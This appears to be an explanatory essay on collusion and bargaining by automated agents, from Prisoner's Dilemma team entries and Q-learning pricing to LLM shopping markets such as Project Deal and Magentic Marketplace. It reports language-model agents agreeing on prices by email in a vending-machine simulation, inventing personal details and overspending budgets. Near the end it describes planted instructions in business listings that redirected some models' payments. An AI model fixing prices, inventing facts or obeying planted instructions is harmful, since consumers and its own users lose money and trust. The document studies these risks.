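Southampton took the first three places in the standard league. Slany and Kienreich, two rival entrants, report the scores in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

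| Place | Program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | StarSN (Southampton) | 117,057 |
| 2 | StarS (Southampton) | 110,611 |
| 3 | StarSL (Southampton) | 110,511 |
| 4 | GRIM (standard strategy) | 100,611 |
| 5 | OmegaTitForTat (Slany and Kienreich) | 100,604 |

The winner scored 16% more than the best outsider. The team also affected how the other programs ranked. GRIM cooperates until its opponent first defects, and then always defects. Slany and Kienreich think it did well because half the field defected against outsiders, and GRIM stopped cooperating with the defectors sooner than other programs did.

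A much smaller team would have been enough to win. Rogers and colleagues later added teams of two to five programs to 18 standard strategies and counted how often a team member won.

| Programs in the team | Wins without errors | Wins when 10% of moves go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 48% |
| 3 | 36% | 86% |
| 4 | 83% | 92% |
| 5 | 90% | 96% |

Errors helped the team because they hurt its rivals more. Two tit-for-tat players can fall into a long series of retaliations after one accidental defection, whereas team members that have recognised each other ignore such defections.

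### The dispute over fairness

Southampton was open about its method. Its announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), describes programs that "collude, rather than compete with each other". *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grossman, 2004) reports that Kendall said nothing in the rules prevented this and that he thought it would be impossible to stop entrants from colluding. The prize was a small plaque and $50.

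One objection is that the team won only because a tournament rewards the highest single score. According to CITP's *Tit for Tat*, a Princeton University blog post, the average Southampton program apparently scored less than tit for tat, so a team that wanted the most total points would have done better to enter tit for tat every time. That may not hold when moves go wrong, because in Rogers and colleagues' simulations with errors, teams of three or more scored higher on average than the best outsider. But that average includes the leader, which gained the most. If each program had represented a different user, the ordinary members' users would have had good reason to complain that their programs gave points away.

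Beaufils and Mathieu (2006), in *Cheating is not playing*, object that such tournaments no longer measure how good a strategy is. In their example, a leader with one helper comes first of five with 105 points, while the helper comes last with 65. Without the helper, the same leader comes last of four. They suggest giving every member of a coalition the coalition's average score, which here would be 85, less than any of the other three programs scored. But the organisers would have to know which programs were working together, which Beaufils and Mathieu acknowledge is often hard to find out.

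Slany and Kienreich complained instead that the organisers let only one member of their team play. They had submitted more than 10,000, each with its own name, and calculated that even 100 more helpers would have given them an easy victory. They had also entered a second team under the name of an invented person, Constantin Ionescu, and the organisers apparently never noticed the connection.

In 2005 the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs, but collusion continued because many more researchers entered teams. Southampton again won the league with errors, by 5%. Slany and Kienreich's team won the league without errors, using a leader called the Godfather and 20 helpers called Hitmen.

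Another proposed fix was to hold repeated rounds and remove the lowest scorer after each, which was expected to eliminate the helpers early. Rogers and colleagues found that this could backfire when moves sometimes go wrong, because their helpers then ranked just below the leader. When the rule removed the program with the lowest total so far, programs outside the team were eliminated first, and teams of three or more won every time.

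Programs can also appear to collude when they are not. In the 2005 league for single entries, Slany and Kienreich noticed that two very low-scoring programs kept cooperating with the winner while it defected against them, so they appeared to be helping it win. But the two programs did the same for Slany and Kienreich's own entry, which had no arrangement with anyone. The winner and their entry both had a routine for repairing broken cooperation, and its moves happened to trigger cooperation from the low-scoring programs. Slany and Kienreich concluded that the suspected collusion was most likely not real.

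### A competition that allowed collusion

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition made collusion an official part of its supply chain league in 2019. Programs in this league run factories and negotiate with suppliers and customers to make a profit. Aydoğan and colleagues report that six programs took part in the basic and collusion tracks. Two more entered a sabotage track, where they tried to minimise everybody's profit so that the organisers could find weaknesses in the rules.

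*Supply Chain Management League 2021* (Mohammed, Areyan Viqueira and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation in which each entrant controlled at most one factory in the basic track and several in the collusion track. The paper calls it "perfectly legal" for copies of one program to collude, for example by trying to corner the market. The copies had reason to help one another without a secret signal, because the same entrant had submitted them all.

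The effect of the collusion was harder to measure. In 2020 the organisers scored each of an entrant's three factories separately and compared entrants by their median score. Suppose three factories would earn 10 each. If one takes a loss to benefit the other two, and the three earn −20, 25 and 25, the median rises from 10 to 25 although the total is still 30. SCML (2021), the league's website for that year, calls this "median-pumping" and announces a change to scoring the factories' combined profit.

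The 2021 winner, M4, scored 383 in the collusion track and 167 in the standard one. Some of that difference may have come from collusion, but the tracks had different conditions. From 2022 the organisers therefore measured how much more an entrant earned running three factories together than running the same factories one at a time (SCML, 2022). An entrant could inflate this difference by performing badly with only one factory, but under the rules, doing so deliberately is cheating.

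SCML (2023) lists only one result in the collusion track, a score of 29 for M5. M5's designer, Kazuki Komori, had also written M4 and the 2020 winner. SCML (2024) announced that the track would not run that year. With so few entrants, the results are weak evidence of how much agents can earn by colluding in a supply chain.

### Two programs that learn to set prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, asked whether programs would collude without being designed to or being able to communicate. They simulated two firms that sell similar products and set prices simultaneously in each period. Customers buy one of the two products or nothing.

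Each unit costs 1 to make. In the Nash equilibrium of a single period, both firms charge about 1.47, which the researchers treat as the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. With 1,000 potential customers per period, each firm earns about 223 at the competitive price and 337 at the monopoly price.

Each program can choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. It stores both firms' prices from the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For each price in each situation, it keeps an estimate of total current and future profit, for a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 numbers.

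After each period, the program updates only the number for the choice it just made. This method is called Q-learning:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate. The discount factor δ sets how much the next period's profit counts compared with this period's, and is 0.95 in the main simulations. Suppose α is 0.15, the old estimate is 6,000, the program has just earned 320, and the best estimate in the new situation is 6,100. The new estimate is

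0.85 × 6,000 + 0.15 × (320 + 0.95 × 6,100) ≈ 6,017

The program either picks the price with the highest estimate or, to learn about the others, picks a price at random. The probability of a random pick starts at 100% and gradually falls. In the example the researchers study most closely, it is about 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million.

They measure the outcome with an index that is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit:

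profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If the firms earn 320 each, the index is (320 − 223) / (337 − 223) = 0.85. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed and ran 1,000 sessions for each. The average gain ranged from 70% to 90%. It was lower with three or four firms, but still substantial.

### How the programs punish a price cut

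High prices do not prove collusion, because programs may have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak simulated Q-learning firms in 2008 and found that they restricted output, which raised prices. But the effect was stronger when the programs had no memory and so couldn't punish a rival. Calvano and colleagues suspect that those programs had learned badly.

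If both firms in this market charge the monopoly price, each has a clear reason to cheat. A firm that cuts its price to about 1.66 earns 412 in the next period instead of 337, a gain of 75. The cut is profitable if its rival does not react. But if both firms then charge the competitive price for even one period, the firm that cut its price loses 337 − 223 = 114, or about 108 after discounting, which is more than it gained.

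When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one period, the other cut its price too. Both kept their prices low for a while, then gradually raised them to the old level. The programs learned this punishment without being programmed to use it and without any prior information about the market.

Calvano and colleagues found that the two programs' final strategies were a Nash equilibrium in about half the sessions of their main example. In the other sessions, a program could have gained only a little by switching strategies, and the average shortfall across all sessions was 0.2%. An opponent would therefore find it hard to exploit these programs once they had finished learning.

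The researchers also lowered δ, the weight the programs give to future profits, to weaken the threat of punishment. When δ fell to 0.35, the profit gain dropped to 16%. This figure overstates the remaining collusion, because the competitive price was not among the 15 prices the programs could choose, and rounding up to the next one would produce a gain of about 12%. The gain rose slightly at even lower values of δ. The researchers think this happened because changing δ also changes how quickly the programs learn.

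Unlike Greenwald and Kephart's repricing shops, the Q-learning programs took into account what a price cut would cost them later.

### Too slow to matter?

With mid-range settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle down. That is about 590 days at one price change a minute and more than 2,300 years at one a day, longer than any shop would tolerate random prices.

Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise much earlier, and that they chose a slow, simple method to show that collusion was possible. A firm could also train a program in a simulation before using it, but this argument is weakened by the possibility that a program trained against a copy of itself might not cooperate with a competitor's different program.

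Other economists doubt that the result would hold if the programs learned differently. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that programs that learn only from the price they actually charged set high prices, while programs that also work out what other prices would have earned set nearly competitive ones. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues answer that Asker's team used programs that explore prices mechanically, and that programs that explore at random do learn genuine collusion. Their answer defends the original finding but confirms that the outcome depends on a technical choice that most users of pricing software would never see.

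A 2024 study by Shidi Deng, Maximilian Schiffer and Martin Bichler partly supports the sceptics. They replaced Q-learning's table of estimates with newer methods based on neural networks and found less collusion. Proximal policy optimisation, a widely used method, was less prone to collusion than the others they tried. A result for one learning method is therefore weak evidence about pricing software in general.

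### German petrol stations

Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu looked for the effect in a real market. German petrol stations must report price changes to a public database, and pricing software that could learn became widely available to them in 2017. The economists did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations that suddenly changed how often they adjusted prices, by how much, and how quickly they reacted to rivals.

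A station might adopt software because its market is already changing, which could make the software look responsible for higher margins. To reduce this problem, the economists predicted each station's adoption from adoption by the rest of its brand, because a decision at a brand's headquarters is less likely to reflect conditions in one station's local market.

Their 2020 working paper gives these results:

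| Local market | Change in margins after adoption |
|---|---|
| One station, no nearby rival | None |
| Two stations, one adopts | None |
| Two stations, both adopt | About 28% higher |

Stations with no rival did not gain, though they should have if the software merely helped stations understand their customers. Weaker competition explains this better. The increase also took about a year to appear after both stations had adopted the software, as might happen if the programs were gradually learning not to undercut each other.

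Still, the economists inferred adoption from prices and never saw the software, so they could not tell whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts or a supplier had designed them to avoid price wars. Two rivals may also have bought from the same supplier. The study is good evidence that competition weakened, but a simulation can identify the cause more precisely.

### One agency bidding for several clients

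Programs don't need to learn to cooperate if one company controls them all. Francesco Decarolis and Gabriele Rovigatti studied this in Google's advertising auctions, where companies bid to appear beside search results. Many advertisers let a specialised agency bid for them, and one agency may represent several competitors.

In a simplified auction, three advertisers value an advertisement at 5, 4 and 2, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If they all bid for themselves, the first wins and pays 4. If one agency represents the first two, it can hold back the second client's bid, so the first pays only 2 and the auctioneer receives 2 less. The second would have lost anyway, so the agency saves one client money without making the other worse off.

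Decarolis and Rovigatti used data from nearly 40 million keyword auctions to study mergers between advertising agencies. These mergers sometimes left competing advertisers with the same agency, for reasons that had little to do with any one keyword. The researchers estimated that the average rise in concentration caused by such mergers reduced Google's revenue by about 11%. Agencies holding down the bids of competing clients may not explain the whole drop, because an agency with more clients also has more data and may bid more skilfully.

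This is the closest precedent for a shopping agent with millions of users. Suppose two users of Meta's Muse want the same second-hand sofa, one for up to 300 and the other for up to 250. If the agent bargains separately for each, the seller can get at least 250 by making them compete. If it serves them as a group, it could make an offer for only one of them and agree on 150. The seller would get less money, and the second user might miss a sofa they could have bought if the first had hesitated. That user would have no way of knowing that the agent had chosen not to bid for them.

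An agency's advertisers can at least ask which competitors it represents. Meta's agent can also answer messages for sellers on Facebook Marketplace, so the same company may supply the agents on both sides of a sale. The advertising study does not show that Meta coordinates its users' offers. But a company in this position could coordinate them with one line of instructions, while two separate pricing programs may need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn to coordinate.

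### Language models as price setters

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, 2024) tested language models in a market like Calvano's. In each period, GPT-4 read the recent prices, sales and profits and its own earlier notes, then set a price and wrote new notes. Its instructions were to maximise its own firm's long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The two firms' agents could not message each other.

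Prices rose above the competitive level within a few hundred periods, which answers much of the objection that programs learn too slowly to collude. A language model's training text already describes price wars, so the model doesn't have to learn about them by trying prices at random.

Small changes in the agents' instructions had a large effect on prices and profits. One version told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. Another reminded it that undercutting its competitor usually increases sales. Both pairs of agents charged more than the competitive price, but prices and profits were much higher with the first version. The researchers found that statements in the agents' notes about avoiding a price war helped to explain the difference. A shop owner could easily write either instruction without thinking about collusion.

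The experiment used GPT-4, which is now an old model, and gave the agents in each pair matching instructions. Real competitors will use different models, prompts and data. The results show how easily such prices can arise, but they can't establish how common they will be.

Agents that can message each other don't have to rely on prices to coordinate. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Kushal Agrawal, Verona Teo and colleagues had language models act as sellers in a continuous double auction. The sellers colluded more when they could talk to one another, though how much they colluded varied between models and changed when the researchers added oversight or pressure from a superior. A marketplace can act on this finding because it decides whether rival sellers' agents can communicate privately.

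In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests whether AI agents can run businesses, described an even clearer case of collusion. It had several language models run competing vending machines in a simulation and instructed them to do whatever it took to end the year with the most money. The models could email one another, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed that they all charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. The three competitors agreed and raised their prices.

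Nobody had told the model to fix prices, but "whatever it takes" is unusually strong encouragement, and a shop would be unwise to use that wording. The contest was also a simulation with a single winner, which makes it more like the 2004 tournament than an ordinary market. Still, it shows that a model can get from a general goal to an explicit cartel in a few emails, whereas Southampton's programs needed a human team to design their cooperation in advance.

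### What competition law covers

American and European law prohibit competitors from agreeing on prices. A firm that keeps its price high because it expects rivals to match any cut has not necessarily made an agreement, even if customers pay as much as they would to a cartel. Calvano and colleagues note that the kind of collusion their programs learned would escape competition authorities, which usually pursue only explicit agreements.

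Using software to carry out a price-fixing agreement does not excuse the people who made it. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the United States to agreeing on prices with other sellers and writing code to carry out the agreement. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, a Lithuanian booking system had sent travel agencies a message about a limit on discounts and then applied the limit automatically. The European Union's highest court held that a court could presume that agencies which knew of the message had taken part in the collusion, unless they had distanced themselves, for example by objecting.

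Collusion is harder to judge when competitors use the same supplier. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, an American appeals court held in 2025 that Las Vegas hotels' separate licences for the same pricing software did not in themselves restrain trade. By contrast, the American government accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents, of using landlords' confidential data to help them avoid competing. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would restrict RealPage's use of such data. The distinction between sharing software and pooling confidential data also matters for shopping agents. Two users who choose the same agent have not agreed on anything, but an agent that uses one user's private limit to bargain for another is pooling information that competitors would normally keep to themselves.

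California went further with a law that took effect in January 2026. The law bans using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and it bans pressuring a business to follow the algorithm's recommended prices. Even this law does not clearly cover two separate programs that learn to keep prices high without a shared supplier.

Language models that agree on prices by email fall between these cases. The agreement is explicit, but the businesses' owners may know nothing about it. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors say that a firm cannot avoid liability by arguing that an algorithm set its prices, and compare the algorithm to an employee under the firm's control. American law is less settled on whether an agent's message can count as an agreement when no person intended one.

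In a policy article, Calvano and colleagues write that algorithmic collusion is a real risk, but that its seriousness is still hard to assess. Investigators may find language models easier to examine than Q-learning programs. They could read the vending-machine agents' proposal for a cartel in their emails, but would find no such proposal in a Q-learning program's table of 3,375 numbers. This advantage disappears if the agents coordinate through prices alone, as Fish's did, or if their operators don't keep the messages.

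## Project Deal: language models trade employees' belongings

Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with its competitors in a simulated vending machine business, but language models have also traded real goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the company ran in December 2025, in which its language model, Claude, bought and sold belongings for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. The goods ranged from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

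### An interview, then no further contact

Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The answers went into the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend. After the experiment, Anthropic gave each employee a gift card for $100, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

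The agents traded in a channel on Slack, the office messaging system. Software picked agents at random to take a turn, in which they could advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal. They wrote in ordinary language rather than using a fixed set of messages. Once trading began, employees could not intervene, and agents did not ask them before agreeing to a deal. Anthropic says it does not think agents should work this way outside an experiment.

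The agents listed more than 500 items and sold roughly a third of them. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $21.50 each. The employees then met and handed over the goods. One agent had offered a free day with its user's dog, and that happened too.

### Four copies of the market

Anthropic ran four markets at once, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one market was real, and all its agents ran on Opus, so nobody lost money by having the weaker model. Employees didn't learn which market was real, or how the four differed, until they had answered a survey about the results.

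This design lets the researchers compare each person's results with Opus and with Haiku. Suppose Ana's goods are popular and bring nine deals with Opus and seven with Haiku, while Ben's bring four and two. Comparing Ana's Haiku result with Ben's Opus result would make Haiku look better, by seven deals to four. But for each person, Opus makes two more deals than Haiku.

The table gives Anthropic's main estimates. The last column shows how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when that figure is below 5%.

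| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per user | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Likelihood that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| User's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 37.8% |

Two extra deals is a lot when the average person made nearly six in each market, counting both purchases and sales. The four markets produced 782 deals in total.

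The price differences were small in dollars, but the items were also inexpensive, with a median price of $12 and an average of $20.05. The average is the fairer comparison because the estimated differences are also averages. Relative to it, Opus agents sold items for about 13% more and bought them for about 12% less than Haiku agents. Some gaps were much wider. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 after several interested buyers pushed up the price, while Haiku asked $40 and accepted $35 after a buyer bargained. Much of the $30 difference in the ruby's price came from the opening prices.

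Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in the price estimates. Prices exist only for completed deals, and the agents chose their own trading partners. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, the estimates partly reflect that skill, which also benefits the user.

The comparison also can't show that everyone would gain by switching to Opus. An Opus agent that reaches a buyer first may take a sale from a Haiku agent, which raises one agent's deal count and lowers the other's. A higher price only moves surplus from the buyer to the seller. The market that counted, which used Opus throughout, produced 186 deals, while the other three, two of which included Haiku agents, averaged about 199. Opus clearly gave people an advantage over colleagues with Haiku, but there is little sign that it made the market as a whole more productive.

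### Unequal agents in simulated shops

Anthropic's price results resemble those of an earlier simulation. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents had the retail price. The seller's agent also had an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget.

Zhu and colleagues used two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger bargainers, as their baseline. When a weaker model replaced the buyer, the price rose by 1% to 2%. When a weaker model replaced the seller, the price fell by 7% to 14%. Sellers lose a much larger share of their profit, although the paper describes them as earning up to 14% less. If a dealer pays 800 for a motorbike and would normally sell it for 940, a price 14% lower is about 808, and the profit drops from 140 to about 8.

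In Project Deal the model mattered about equally for buyers and sellers. The simulation's results probably differed because its products had a published retail price. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 settled only 6% below that price on average, so a weak buyer had little discount to lose, while a weak seller could accept far less. A second-hand ruby has no such reference price. The average payment in the simulated comparison was about $1.4 million, so its percentages come mostly from property and may not hold for a phone.

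Some agents overspent, even though they were instructed to reject any deal above the user's budget. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded the budget in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, and OpenAI's o3, the best bargainer overall, in 2.7%. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest rate, 0.4%, but it failed to close many deals. Bargaining well and staying within a budget are evidently separate abilities, and users need both. Agents overspent only when the budget was below the retail price, so the overspending would affect the people with the least money to spare.

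Generous budgets caused a different problem. Some buyers' agents told the seller how much they could spend and then agreed to pay more than the retail price. Discounts were also nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest, which the researchers attribute to agents settling early when they have money to spare. Part of that gap exists because the lowest budget was only 80% of the seller's cost, so any deal within it required a steep discount. That does not explain why some agents paid more than the retail price. A user is safer giving an agent a limit for each item than access to an account balance.

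These models and the two in Project Deal are now old, and newer ones may rarely make such mistakes. But if a shop can afford a better model than its customers can, the inequality may remain even as both models improve.

### Did people notice?

Employees with the weaker agent did not seem to realise they were worse off. Employees rated each deal's fairness from 1, unfair to one side, to 7, unfair to the other. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. These averages could result from mostly fair deals or from equal numbers of deals unfair to each side.

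The survey also asked people to rank their overall results in the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's result and 11 preferred Haiku's. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent might not know they are worse off.

That is plausible, but 28 people are too few to establish it. At least 20 of them would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the survey can't show whether nobody noticed or a modest majority did. People were also ranking whole bundles of goods, so someone who preferred Haiku's bundle because it included a better book may still have noticed that the book cost $3 more.

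However, the employees had an advantage over ordinary users because the survey showed them all four results. The bike's owner could see that another agent had sold it for $65. Someone who uses a single agent sees only the $38, which looks reasonable for a broken bike. But the employees also had less reason to investigate because the stakes were small. Few people would look into a difference of $3, though many would if the item were a car.

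### Telling an agent to bargain hard

Some employees used the interview to choose a bargaining style. One told the agent to negotiate hard and start with very low offers. Another worried that colleagues would see them as a haggler and asked it to be nice. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which people had asked for aggressive bargaining.

The instruction had no detectable effect. Aggressive sellers' items were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, a difference that chance could easily produce. They sold for about $6 more, but their owners had set asking prices about $26 higher. Once the researchers accounted for this, the difference shrank to around $1 and was not significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, which was not significant either.

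The agents did respond to their users' instructions. One employee, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent used a speech about drought and dust storms to advertise a plush dog.

The evidence about instructions is weaker than the evidence about models. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but people chose their own instructions, and those who wanted hard bargaining may have owned different kinds of goods. A remark about style is also a much smaller change than the detailed prompts in MIT's negotiation contest, where some agents did far better than others. Anthropic notes that its result is in tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) summarises that study as showing that people's personality traits affected the instructions they wrote, and through them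 how their agents negotiated.

Friendly conditions may have mattered too. The traders were colleagues who would meet to exchange the goods, every agent was a version of Claude, and nobody had a business to protect. A professional reseller's agent might gain or lose more from a tough approach. According to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), Anthropic has since asked law firms how an agent can press its client's case and still respect the other side.

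### What the agents didn't know

One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had judged his taste well but didn't know he had that snowboard. A ten-minute interview leaves many gaps like this, and the employee couldn't fill them once trading started.

Agents sometimes made up details they had not been given. While arranging the day with the dog, one apologised for a slow reply and blamed a move to a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was imitating someone chatting online. This did no harm, but an agent that invented a service history for a used car could get its user into serious trouble with the buyer.

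Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel published in September, measured how much an agent learns from a short conversation. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Agents then traded the books. Each employee had also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs of books.

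Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent got about 27 right, where tossing a coin would get 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for so short a conversation, but the agent was still wrong about nearly two choices in five. The researchers found that the agents traded well but knew too little about their users, which was the main reason the market fell short. Organisers of the older negotiation contests had removed this obstacle by supplying a utility function.

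Anthropic also re-ran each book market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. This supports Project Deal's finding, and because the researchers set the instructions, the result doesn't depend on which employees had asked for tough bargaining. But Anthropic ran both experiments on its own staff and with its own models.

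### Kasbah and Project Deal

Project Deal repeated much of Kasbah's one-day trial of 1996, with language models in place of price curves.

| | Kasbah's one-day trial | Project Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 171 guests, about 255 trades in six hours | 69 employees, 186 deals in a week |
| What users specified | One of nine goods, a desired price, a limit and one of three price curves | Goods, prices, wishes and bargaining style, in a short interview |
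| How far users intervened | They changed or deleted agents 6.5 times on average | Not at all once trading began |
| What agents could say | A request for a price, or an offer that the other agent accepted or refused | Anything, in ordinary language |
| What failed | Users overspent across several agents, a false rumour moved prices, and agents kept offering goods already sold in person | An agent bought a duplicate snowboard, agents invented personal details, and weaker agents got worse prices |

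Project Deal's agents, unlike Kasbah's, could infer from a description that a folding bike might suit someone who had asked for a bike of any kind. One employee, Mikaela, let an agent buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose ping-pong balls.

Project Deal also gave each person a single agent for all their trades. That agent could keep track of the whole $100, whereas each of a Kasbah user's agents followed its own limit.

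Better technology only partly explains why Project Deal succeeded while Kasbah's later campus market had hardly any trades. Project Deal and Kasbah's 1996 trial both gathered willing people in one place, gave them money to spend and set a date for the exchange. In the campus market, people spent their own money and had no closing date. A marketplace that used Claude but didn't give people $100 to spend might have just as few trades.

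The Kasbah team concluded that people would accept agents only if they could understand and control them. Project Deal's users could do neither during the trading, yet most said they would take part again and 46% said they would pay for such a service. This counts against the strongest version of the Kasbah team's claim. But saying you would pay is easier than paying, and these users were volunteers from the company that makes Claude and had little to lose.

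Giving employees back some control, such as approval of each deal, would have fixed only some of what went wrong. The snowboard's buyer would have refused the purchase at once, but the bike's owner might well have approved a sale at $38, with no way of knowing that a better agent could have got $65.

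## Magentic Marketplace: language models as shoppers and shops

The sellers in Project Deal were colleagues who had no reason to cheat one another. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market simulated by Microsoft researchers, in which language models act for both customers and competing businesses. In some experiments, one of the businesses lies. The best models bought almost perfectly when they started from a good shortlist. They did worse when they had to do the searching themselves, and they usually took the first offer they received.

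### Ordering from a simulated restaurant

The main market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented by the researchers. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in the other.

Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras. For example, a customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched a directory, messaged businesses' agents to ask about prices and extras, and received proposals listing items, quantities and prices. It completed a deal by paying for a proposal. Only customers' agents could search or pay, and only businesses' agents could make proposals.

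The researchers scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

The fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The value is twice the average price of the items. If the dish costs $11 on average, the right meal is worth $22, and a customer who pays $10 for it gains $12. If the customer required live music and the restaurant has none, the customer loses the full $10.

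Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all purchases. It excludes what the businesses earn, so, unlike market efficiency, it falls when a customer pays more for the same meal.

### Good shortlists and realistic search

The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and several smaller open models, running each experiment five times. With ideal search, an agent started with the three businesses that best matched its customer's request and only had to ask about details and choose one. GPT-4.1 came close to the best possible welfare, which was about $2,200 in the restaurant market, or $22 per customer. The paper reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash also came close, but Microsoft's blog post *Magentic Marketplace* instead lists GPT-5 and two versions of Claude Sonnet alongside GPT-4.1.

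With realistic search, an agent had to write its own query and read pages of ten results. The directory matched queries only against menu items. The commercial models still did better than a simple rule that bought from the cheapest business with the right items. That rule did not account for extras, so it often bought meals that were worth nothing to the customer. The agents avoided some of these mistakes by asking questions.

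However, they did not generally beat a rule that picked at random among businesses with both the right items and the right extras. In this market, identifying those businesses mattered more than finding the lowest price among them.

### More results, worse purchases

An agent can read a hundred search results far faster than a person can, so a longer list ought to help it. The researchers raised the maximum number of results from 3 to 100, and welfare fell for every model they tested. These are approximate figures from the restaurant market:

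| Model | Welfare with up to 3 results | Welfare with up to 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $2,000 | $1,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | $1,850 | $1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,800 | $600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $1,700 | $1,350 |
| GPT-4o | $1,550 | $1,450 |

The blog post's text gives GPT-5's lower figure as $1,400, but its chart and the paper's reported fall of 44% both indicate about $1,100. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the fall may be smaller at the model's normal settings.

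Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, sent over 100 messages per customer, but its purchases still got worse.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill up the model's context and make a poor proposal more likely to arrive early. They add that the effect may come partly from their own design and may not occur in every market of this kind.

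A developer could avoid much of the loss by having the agent read only the first few results. But the user would then depend heavily on whoever ranks the results, and a marketplace that sells its top places to businesses might not put the three best matches there.

### Taking the first proposal

Another experiment measured how often agents chose the first, second or third proposal they received. GPT-4o chose the first every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 93.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.7%, according to Microsoft. GPT-4.1 had the least extreme result, in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

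The paper describes agents' preference for early proposals as a 10- to 30-fold advantage "for response speed over quality", which is stronger than the evidence supports. The ratio compares how often agents chose early and late proposals. It does not show how much worse a fast business's offer could be and still win. GPT-4.1's ratio in the contractor market was only 4.5.

The sample also looks small. All of these percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, so each may rest on as few as 15 choices. In that case, Sonnet 4.5's ratio of 14 to 1 would reflect 14 choices against one. The preference for the first proposal is still clear, because it appeared in every model that bought anything, but its exact size is uncertain.

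Accepting the first proposal does little harm if every business on the shortlist is a good match, which is probably why the same models did so well with ideal search. It does much more harm when the agent has contacted a dozen unsuitable restaurants and one of them replies first.

### False credentials and planted instructions

The researchers next let a business put manipulative text in its description. They compared an honest description with five kinds of manipulation:

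- invented awards and certificates
- invented reviews and claims of popularity
- false warnings about the dangers of competing businesses
- a planted instruction telling customers' agents to choose this business
- a more aggressive planted instruction, presented as an emergency and combined with false accusations against competitors

The last two are prompt injection, the technique Inject+Voss used in MIT's negotiation contest.

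Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the manipulation attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted all of them except the aggressive instruction, which influenced it in the restaurant market. Planted instructions could redirect all of the payments made by GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b to the manipulator. GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, both small open models, also paid the manipulator more when it invented awards or popularity.

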